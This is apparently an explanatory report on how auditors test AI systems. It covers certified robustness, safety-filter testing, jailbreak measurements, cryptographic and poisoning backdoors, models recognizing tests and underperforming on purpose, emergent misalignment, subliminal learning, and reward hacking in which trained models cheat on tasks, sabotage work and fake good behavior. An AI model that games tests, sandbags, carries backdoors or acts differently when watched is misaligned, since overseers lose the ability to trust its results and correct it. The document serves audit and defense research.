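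The proof assumes nothing about how the original classifier works, so an auditor can apply it using only queries. The auditor has to estimate pA by sampling, so the 3/n bound applies again. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, pA is at least 0.997 with 95 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 when σ is 0.5. The radius is 1.72 with 10,000 copies and 2.01 with 100,000, so a hundred times as many queries increase the guaranteed distance by less than half.

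Robustness costs accuracy, because the noise makes every photograph harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Guaranteed distance | Photographs with a correct and guaranteed answer | Photographs with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. To rely on it, a developer must run the model many times on noisy copies of every photograph that customers submit, then take a vote. The guarantee also doesn't make the answer correct, since a smoothed classifier can consistently mislabel a dog as a wolf. And it covers only changes that are small by this measure of distance. Tilting a photograph slightly may leave it looking much the same to a person but change thousands of pixels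 a lot. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that cover regions of other shapes, along with a series of negative results about the method.

The method does not transfer well to language models. Adding 0.5 to the word "loan" has no meaning. An auditor with deeper access could add noise to the numbers that represent words inside the model, but the guarantee would then cover only small changes to those numbers, while a hostile user can rewrite the whole message. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning in text, since "approve the loan" and "do not approve the loan" differ by two words. Finally, a chatbot may word its answer differently for each noisy copy, which leaves no votes to count. A safety filter that answers only "block" or "allow" avoids this last problem but not the others.

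### Testing a safety filter and the system around it

No such guarantee exists for chatbots in open conversation, so auditors have to test the chatbots' risk controls by attacking them. They first need a statement of what the controls should stop. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state this requirement and the kind of attacker they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that the safeguards work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. It also recommends that third parties gather the evidence or check the developer's.

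Anthropic published such a statement for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor conversations with the model and block those that look like preparation for a cyberattack. According to Anthropic, the classifiers should block all requests to write ransomware. They should also block requests to write code that exploits a security flaw. Security professionals do this legitimately, but the company cannot yet verify who is asking. The classifiers may block a scan of public computer systems, but should allow ordinary debugging. These categories let a tester distinguish a failure from an intended result.

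A tester can then examine a filter by itself. Suppose a filter is tested on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. It lets through 10 of the harmful ones (1 percent) and wrongly blocks 300 of the harmless ones (3 percent). At those rates, if 1,000 of a day's 10 million real requests are harmful, the filter will let through about 10 of them and block about 300,000 harmless ones. A report that gave only the percentage of harmful requests let through would omit the wrongly blocked ones and make the filter look better than its users will find it.

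The filter is usually one of several layers. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers around them and analyzes use afterwards to find abuse. Suppose the model refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests and the filter catches 99 of 100. If their failures are unrelated, one request in 10,000 gets past both. If the same requests defeat both, one in 100 does. An auditor who tests the model and the filter separately cannot tell which is the case without also testing the complete system. But a test of the complete system can miss a broken filter, because the model may refuse every test request on its own, so the auditor needs both kinds of test.

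Testing everything at once is often impractical, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. It describes how a developer could test the parts separately, combine the results into an estimate of how far the safeguards slow attackers down, and use this in a model of the overall risk. The developer would set the acceptable level of risk in advance and change the safeguards or restrict the product if the modelled risk exceeded it. Unlike a bare percentage, this connects test results to a decision, but the risk estimate depends heavily on assumptions about who will attack and how often.

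AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, using a method that was already public. Experts needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new method to do the same with another system, released six months later.

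This is good evidence that the second system was much harder to misuse in that way. It is weaker evidence about AI systems in general, because AISI found that protection varied greatly between companies and was often much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably better protected. The number of hours can also fall quickly. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

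Before Fable 5's release, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. Suppose they spent 3,000 hours, and every hour had the same small chance of success. The 3/n calculation would then put the rate below one success in 1,000 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled attackers each spent an hour on the model after its release, they could still expect up to one success between them.

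Anthropic released the model on June 9. By June 12 the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Access resumed on July 1.

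The bypass was consistent with the earlier result, because the testers had reported only that they found no universal jailbreak, and this one was narrow. Anthropic considers it minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in that conclusion, although it also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99 percent figure applies to one technique that the classifier's developers had already seen, so it does not measure how well the classifier would work against unfamiliar techniques.

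OpenAI tests its model GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then runs new automated attacks. But the choice of attacks can make a monitoring system look more reliable than it is, as AISI described in a case study published in November 2026. Results from even a well-designed test can become outdated within weeks. After launching Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter, Anthropic rewrote its rules to let more harmless requests through, so a tester's results for the first filter do not apply to the second.

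### Backdoors that no query can find

More tests, or better ones, would reduce most of the problems described so far. But a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present, can go undetected no matter how many tests are run. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train its loan model. The company could hide a backdoor in the model and then charge applicants for small changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, that would make the bank approve them.

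One way to build this uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The dishonest company makes the model check whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

To find an input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original, an auditor would have to forge a signature. Any practical way to find the backdoor through queries would therefore also break the signature scheme, and cryptographers have good reasons to think that secure schemes exist. If forging a signature required guessing a 128-bit number, an auditor who had sent a billion queries a second since the beginning of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of having found the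 trigger. The attack requires inputs large enough to hold a signature, such as photographs or long documents. The small loan scorer is safe from it because an auditor could try all 214,200 possible applications.

Reading the code would help an auditor find this backdoor if the signature check is in the running code, where Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide it. The auditor would see a loan program checking signatures for no good reason, but still could not produce a working trigger. If the company built the check into the model's weights instead, only an auditor who examined the weights would have a chance of noticing it.

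Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who examines the weights. It works in a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest company uses the right training program and the right data, but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. The numbers look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to any input reverses the model's decision. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can distinguish this model from one without the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data.

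Reading the training code would not help here unless the code included the doctored source of random numbers. The auditor could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them, but such proofs require far more computation than the training itself.

These results prove that undetectable backdoors are possible, not that anyone has put one in a commercial product. The signature method works for any model, but the method that stays hidden when someone inspects the weights covers only simple networks. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a similar backdoor could survive the training modern networks go through. An outsider who can only plant poisoned training data is also more limited than a dishonest developer. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on such data, a defender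 with the weights and enough examples of the trigger can work out the rule behind it. The defender still has to get those examples, and an attacker can make them very rare.

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a form of randomized smoothing works even on a maliciously designed model, because the added noise drowns out small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a trigger that requires a larger change. Adding enough noise to block that trigger as well might make the model too inaccurate to use.

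### Models that recognize tests

A language model may also behave differently in tests even if no one has planted a backdoor. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." Evidence for it has accumulated since 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for.

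*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the same ability inside six models. The researchers trained probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish prompts written for tests from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model correctly identified the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects how the models behave.

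So far, there is limited evidence that models behave differently when they notice they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior. In an automated search of more than 2,700 records of its past tests, AISI found a few cases in which a model noticed the test and acted differently, but none in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to do badly. AISI also found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly, and it acknowledges that its search could have missed such behavior.

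Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90 percent of them. Only 1,000 of the auditor's 10,000 clean tests then provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, so the 3/n bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. If the model recognizes every test, the results set no limit on failures.

Reading the source code would show that a system behaves differently during an audit only if programmers had written that difference in, as Volkswagen's did, or if the running code sent the auditor's account to a different version of the model. It would not reveal an ability the model had learned, although training code might show that the developer rewarded the model in settings that resemble an audit.

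Access to a model's internal activity gives auditors more evidence. AISI found that probes of this activity could detect deliberate underperformance in small models on easy and hard tasks, while monitors that used only the model's output and written reasoning became less accurate as tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complex task, both methods lost accuracy, partly because genuine mistakes can look deliberate.

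Auditors can also make tests more like real use. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model in a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. Realistic tasks give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but a simulation may still differ from real work in ways its designers overlook.

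Records of real use avoid this problem because they contain no test for the model to recognize. If an auditor draws 30,000 past conversations at random and finds no harmful answer, probably fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations from the sampled period contained one. This requires complete logs, permission to read customers' conversations and a reliable way to spot harmful answers.

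## What does a review of training data find, and what does it miss?

A reviewer who opens the bank's 100,000 old loan records may find that only 500 of them belong to borrowers under 25. That is a good reason to test the loan scorer on young applicants, but it doesn't show how the scorer treats them. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out that the same data can produce a discriminatory hiring system or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. They think a reviewer can learn more from training data about how careful the developer was, including whether anyone cleaned the data, balanced it across groups of people and recorded where each item came from.

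### Reviewing the loan records

The reviewer begins with an inventory of every dataset used to train the model, with its source, dates and size. Suppose the bank's list adds up to 100,000 loans but the training file holds 112,000. The extra 12,000 come from a credit card company that the bank took over. That company counted customers as in default after 60 days without payment, while the bank waits 90. Either definition is reasonable, but mixing them makes the card customers look riskier than they are. Yoo notes that knowing where data came from may be particularly important when a developer reuses it for a new purpose. The reviewer also needs separate proof that the bank trained on this file and not on a messier one.

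Next, the reviewer reads a sample. A random 1,000 records would include only about five borrowers under 25, so the reviewer draws extra records from that group.

To check coverage, the reviewer compares the records with the people who apply now. If people under 25 make up 8 percent of today's applicants but only 0.5 percent of the records, they are badly underrepresented. The number of defaults matters even more. If 5 percent of the 500 young borrowers in the records defaulted, the model has only 25 examples of young people defaulting.

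Economic conditions need the same check. If every loan dates from years of low unemployment, the records cannot show who defaults in a recession. Yoo gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose algorithm did so well that the fund became the largest in the world. It collapsed in 1998, reportedly because Russia's debt default created circumstances the algorithm had never encountered.

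Each loan record has a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", and some labels are wrong. If a reviewer checks 500 random labels against payment histories and finds 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.6 to 6.1 percent. Where the errors occur may matter more than how many there are. If 18 of the 20 come from one branch that recorded late payers as defaulters, the model may learn that people who live near that branch are bad risks. An accuracy test will not reveal this if the test records contain the same mistake.

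Overlap between training data and test data can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a language model answers 67 percent of an exam's 1,000 questions correctly, and a search finds 200 of the questions in its training data. The model gets 95 percent of those 200 right and 60 percent of the others. Unless the 200 questions were easier, 60 percent is the better estimate of its ability. A search for strings of a dozen words that appear in both the exam and the training data will find copied questions but miss translated or reworded ones.

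Finally, the reviewer checks whether filters did what the developer claims. This requires samples of both the documents a filter removed and those it kept. Suppose a filter for dangerous material removed 100,000 documents from a corpus of 10 million. In a sample of 500 removed documents, 400 are dangerous, so the filter caught about 80,000 dangerous documents. In a sample of 3,000 kept documents, none is dangerous, but by the 3/n bound there could still be up to 9,900 dangerous documents among those kept. The filter therefore probably caught at least 89 percent of the dangerous documents. The reviewer can also run the filter on documents already known to be dangerous. If the developer has deleted the removed documents, nobody can check how much harmless material the filter removed.

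### Searching billions of documents

OLMo 2 32B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents. Someone who read one a minute, day and night, would need about 6,000 years to finish. Reviewers therefore use software to choose what to read. Keyword searches take little computation but flag many harmless documents. Classifiers are more accurate but take more computation. Reviewers can also use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files, to find copies of images that authorities already know to be illegal, without anyone looking at them.

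An exact phrase is easy to find even in a corpus this large. Software sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there, which puts all copies of a phrase next to each other. A search that halves the sorted list at each step can then find the phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in about 42 steps.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index of this kind to connect a model's answers to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus and keeps the ones with the most unusual wording. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In one example, OLMo connects Seattle's Space Needle with the 1962 World's Fair, and the user can open web pages with the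 same wording to judge how reliable they are. In another, the model solves a competition problem, and the tool finds one of its calculations word for word in the training data. This match gives an auditor less reason to think the model worked out that step by itself.

A match proves that the text is in the corpus, but not that it caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Thousands of other documents may contain the same fact in different words, and the model might have written the same sentence without the matching document. Finding no match proves even less, because a model can repeat a document's content in new words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first.

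Influence functions come closer to measuring causes because they use a model's internal calculations to estimate how much each training example affected an answer. However, Liu and colleagues consider that they require far too much computation for trillions of tokens. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the documents in question and compare the two versions, but for a large commercial model, this would cost as much as building the original.

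### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known review of a training dataset covered LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to web images with their captions, published by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 3,226 entries were suspected child sexual abuse material. Outside organizations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

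Thiel's count of abuse images in LAION's dataset amounts to about one entry in 1.8 million. A reviewer would have needed to open roughly 5.4 million links at random for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Thiel narrowed the search with safety scores that LAION's software had given the images, then compared the candidates with hashes of known abuse images. The count was a minimum, because many links no longer worked and a hash cannot identify an image that nobody has reported.

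LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organizations. The cleaning could not change models already trained on the images. Thiel could review the dataset because LAION had published its list of links, whereas outsiders cannot search a company's private dataset this way.

### Does removing dangerous text make a model safer?

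A developer may say that its model cannot help build a biological weapon because the training data contained nothing useful on the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data can prevent a model from giving such help. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on data filtered to remove biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

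The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed more than 8 percent of the main corpus. A less strict version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

The filtered models did about as well as someone guessing on questions that gave no answer options to compare, and they did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that a developer adds after the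 main training.

This protection weakens when the model can look up the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when given a relevant scientific abstract, so a model that can search the web may regain much of the knowledge the filter removed. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this problem. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

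O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to get than processor time, since the collection of documents and test questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behavior. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, which sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but can become toxic or willing to help with harmful requests without any precise knowledge. If they are right, proof of thorough filtering is good evidence that a model lacks certain knowledge, but poor evidence that it will behave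 well.

The experiment's models were small by commercial standards, and its questions measured real danger only indirectly. Still, it provides the kind of evidence outsiders rarely get about commercial models. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, several large developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

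### A few hundred poisoned documents

A filter can remove only what its designers thought to look for. An attacker can try to plant a backdoor by putting documents on the web and hoping that a developer collects them. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

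Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a backdoor takes nearly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

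Suppose 250 of the billion documents in a corpus are poisoned. By the 3/n bound, a reviewer would have to read 3 / 0.00000025 = 12 million random documents for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. At a minute each, reading them would take 23 years without a break. The reviewer would also have to recognize the document as an attack, which is hard because the web is full of harmless gibberish. A targeted search, such as one for strange phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, has a better chance, but an attacker can choose a trigger that doesn't stand out.

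Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that much of the effect fades. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that poisoned public discussions pushed models toward particular answers. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The largest had only 1.3 billion weights, so this is weak evidence about commercial models.

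The other follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), tested models with up to 4 billion weights. When poison made up 0.01 or 0.0005 percent of the corpus, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 percent of prompts after full post-training. Even the smaller share is about three times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models. But when poison made up 0.1 percent, the backdoor in a 4-billion-weight model hardly worked before post-training and worked on 20 percent of prompts afterwards, if the researchers allowed 32 attempts at each. An auditor who tested the model only before post-training would have missed the backdoor.

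The figure of 250 is therefore good evidence that nobody can rule out poisoning by reading random documents, but much weaker evidence that so few poisoned documents could let someone take control of a finished chatbot.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Some training data changes a model in ways that a reviewer would not expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A reviewer could have noticed the security flaws, but would probably have predicted only that the model would write insecure programs.

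Later work shows that the effect is less common than the first results implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original 20 percent rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently.

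Those two models each had more than 200 billion weights, so the result should not reassure a regulator worried about the largest models. Stopping training early may be a remedy, because the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven training runs with this broader misalignment, stopping early prevented it while the model kept at least 90 percent of what it had learned about the task.

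Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These models showed almost no broad misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers caused the misalignment in the other models. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so an auditor with only a single score may not know what to look for.

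Data that looks respectable can also make a model unsafe. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some broad misalignment in models fine-tuned on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though less than in models fine-tuned on the most downvoted answers. Fine-tuning itself may explain part of this, since Schreiber and Goldstein note that further training on any narrow subject can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

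*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict such effects by reading the data. It asked them more than 5,000 questions of the form "would fine-tuning this model on this dataset make it more deceptive?" and compared their forecasts with what happened. On a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 51 percent.

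A more elaborate system scored 70 percent. It combined an AI model's reading of the data with how often each problem had appeared in earlier training runs and how the model being fine-tuned had behaved beforehand. In the researchers' full test set, about 22 percent of cases went wrong. If the system is right 70 percent of the time about both good and bad cases, for every 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 bad ones and wrongly flag about 23 of the 78 good ones. An auditor could use these forecasts to decide what to test first, but not to approve or reject a dataset. The researchers measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to those may not match how it acts in conversation.

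Knowing the data can also help an auditor choose better tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of good behavior to repair it. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but when its instructions resembled its coding data, it still gave a substantial number to two of the eight questions. An auditor who knew about the insecure code would have had a reason to try such instructions.

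### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student through numbers. Researchers call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

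Gisler and colleagues used teacher models that favored particular animals to paraphrase ordinary sentences, and another model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. They then trained a student model on the paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the sentences were unrelated to animals, and by 18 points when they insulted dolphins. A reviewer who read those insults would be unlikely to expect the student to favor dolphins more. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

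Statistical checks can fail as well. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the original effect, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a favorite animal from ordinary ones. The classifier scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. A more sophisticated classifier might have done better.

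The effect varies widely in strength. In the same experiments, one student trained on numbers from a pro-Trump teacher gave Donald Trump's name in 78 percent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for a student of an ordinary teacher. But Ministral 8B, one of the three models tested, showed almost no effect with any teacher.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a method that takes less computation because it trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves them unchanged. It also usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. The title is somewhat stronger than the experiments support. Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with OpenAI's models,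 and OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether those results involved LoRA. Developers do use LoRA, so a reviewer should ask which training method they chose.

The relationship between the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it also matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model was trained on numbers from an OLMo model, and vice versa, none of the three animal preferences carried over. The reviewer therefore needs to know which model wrote the data, what instructions it had, and whether it shares an ancestor with the model under review. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it may work where reading the text does not. For example, if a developer's records show that last year's chatbot wrote 10,000 of the training conversations,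 the auditor can ask to test that chatbot.

Researchers are also working on ways to clean the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks it examined. It also presents a method that can identify and block the hidden traits without making the student worse at its task. The method has worked in experiments with a small model and animal preferences, so a developer would still need to show that it works on the traits that matter for safety.

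### Tasks and reward rules

A data inventory made before reinforcement learning cannot include the model's attempts at its tasks, because the model has not made them yet. A reviewer has to see the tasks, the rules that decide the reward, and a sample of the attempts with their scores. When Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, for example, the fault was in the scoring.

Flaws in the tasks are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, asked to look for ways to cheat on 1,860 tasks, could pass 409 of them (22 percent) without doing the work. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of tasks, they could cheat on 47 of 89. Because the models were asked to look for cheats, these figures measure how many tasks are vulnerable, not how often a model would cheat in ordinary training.

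Scoring programs can also reject correct work, which is like a label error in the loan records. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard programming tasks, in which the scoring programs for at least 59.4 percent of the tasks rejected correct solutions. It also cites a test in which an AI judge detected malicious software repairs with only 55.4 percent accuracy, so an auditor should not rely on a model's judgment alone.

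One review before training is not enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, reports that the developers audited their tasks in advance but still made 305 fixes to 114 collections of tasks during training, as the agents got better at earning rewards. Some programming tasks had the solution in their file history, and others had no problem statement.

Cheating on such tasks can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Avalon-M1* cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage work and fake good behavior. A reviewer who finds a broken coding task should also look for harm outside coding.

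The developer's own progress charts may not show the problem. Suppose a model at first solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 10, so the scoring program accepts 60 answers. Later it solves 35 honestly and cheats on 55, so the program accepts 90. The chart shows a large improvement even though the model has become worse at the tasks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) produced this pattern in small simulations. Independently checking some of the accepted answers provided the information missing from the scores. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes that developers also look for faults in the scoring program before training, by giving it wrong answers and seeing which ones it accepts.

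Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, wants outside assessors to review whole training runs. They would examine saved versions of the model from different stages, its attempts at tasks, the reward signals, the fine-tuning data and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit, but the review it describes would cover faults that an inventory of documents would miss.

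Scoring programs are source code, so if a developer opens its training data but keeps all its code secret, an auditor cannot read the rules that determined which behavior was rewarded in training. A law that gives authorities access to "training data" may not clearly cover those rules. The developer could let the auditor submit answers and see their scores, but this would be another black-box test, and the auditor could miss a rule that applies only in rare conditions.

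## How can an auditor trust the evidence while secrets stay protected?

When a bank opens its loan scorer to an auditor, the model's weights or the customers' records might leak to a rival. The auditor, meanwhile, worries that the bank could hand over a cleaned-up copy of its loan records, or a model that treats young applicants well while using a different one on real applicants.

Verifying evidence and protecting secrets need different solutions. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may still be looking at the wrong file, and proof that a file is genuine doesn't stop someone from copying it.

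### Reading rooms, confidentiality duties and intermediaries

A developer can let the auditor examine secret material in a supervised reading room instead of handing over copies. The auditor works on the developer's computers, without a phone or an internet connection, and someone checks any notes before the notes leave the room. Barr's team studied Toyota's source code in a guarded room like this. This makes copying difficult, but it also slows the work, because auditors cannot use their own search and testing software unless the developer agrees to install it. The developer's staff may also see what the auditor is looking for.

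Anthropic is trying a looser version with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators such as METR to see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

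An intermediary has to keep secrets too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see what the model writes. New employees practice answering awkward questions. Under the policy, staff should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, since people can work out by elimination what it does have access to.

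In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information was obtained in either case, but it calls both incidents near-misses and has since spent more on security. Developers are therefore right to ask how an auditor will protect their secrets, though these incidents don't show that auditors are more likely to leak them than a developer's own staff or suppliers.

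A research interface reduces the amount of data an outsider has to keep safe. Approved researchers can query the data without getting a copy of the records. An auditor might ask for the default rate of borrowers under 25 at each of the bank's branches and receive a table. The interface needs limits, because several harmless answers can reveal a secret when combined. If seven young borrowers in a village defaulted, and the count falls to six when the auditor leaves out one street, then a young borrower on that street defaulted.

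Outside evaluators of advanced models often get limited access, information and time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, which leaves a lot to negotiation.

### Different disclosures for different people

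A developer does not have to choose between telling everyone and telling no one. The bank could divide its disclosures like this:

| Audience | What they could see | Protection for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A refused applicant | The facts that lowered the score, and what would have changed the result | The formula stays secret |
| The public | Error rates by age and sex, and the years and regions the loans cover | Totals instead of individual records |
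| An approved auditor | The loan records, weights and training settings | A reading room and a duty of confidentiality |
| A regulator or court | All of the above, and the source code where the law allows it | Closed proceedings and penalties for leaks |

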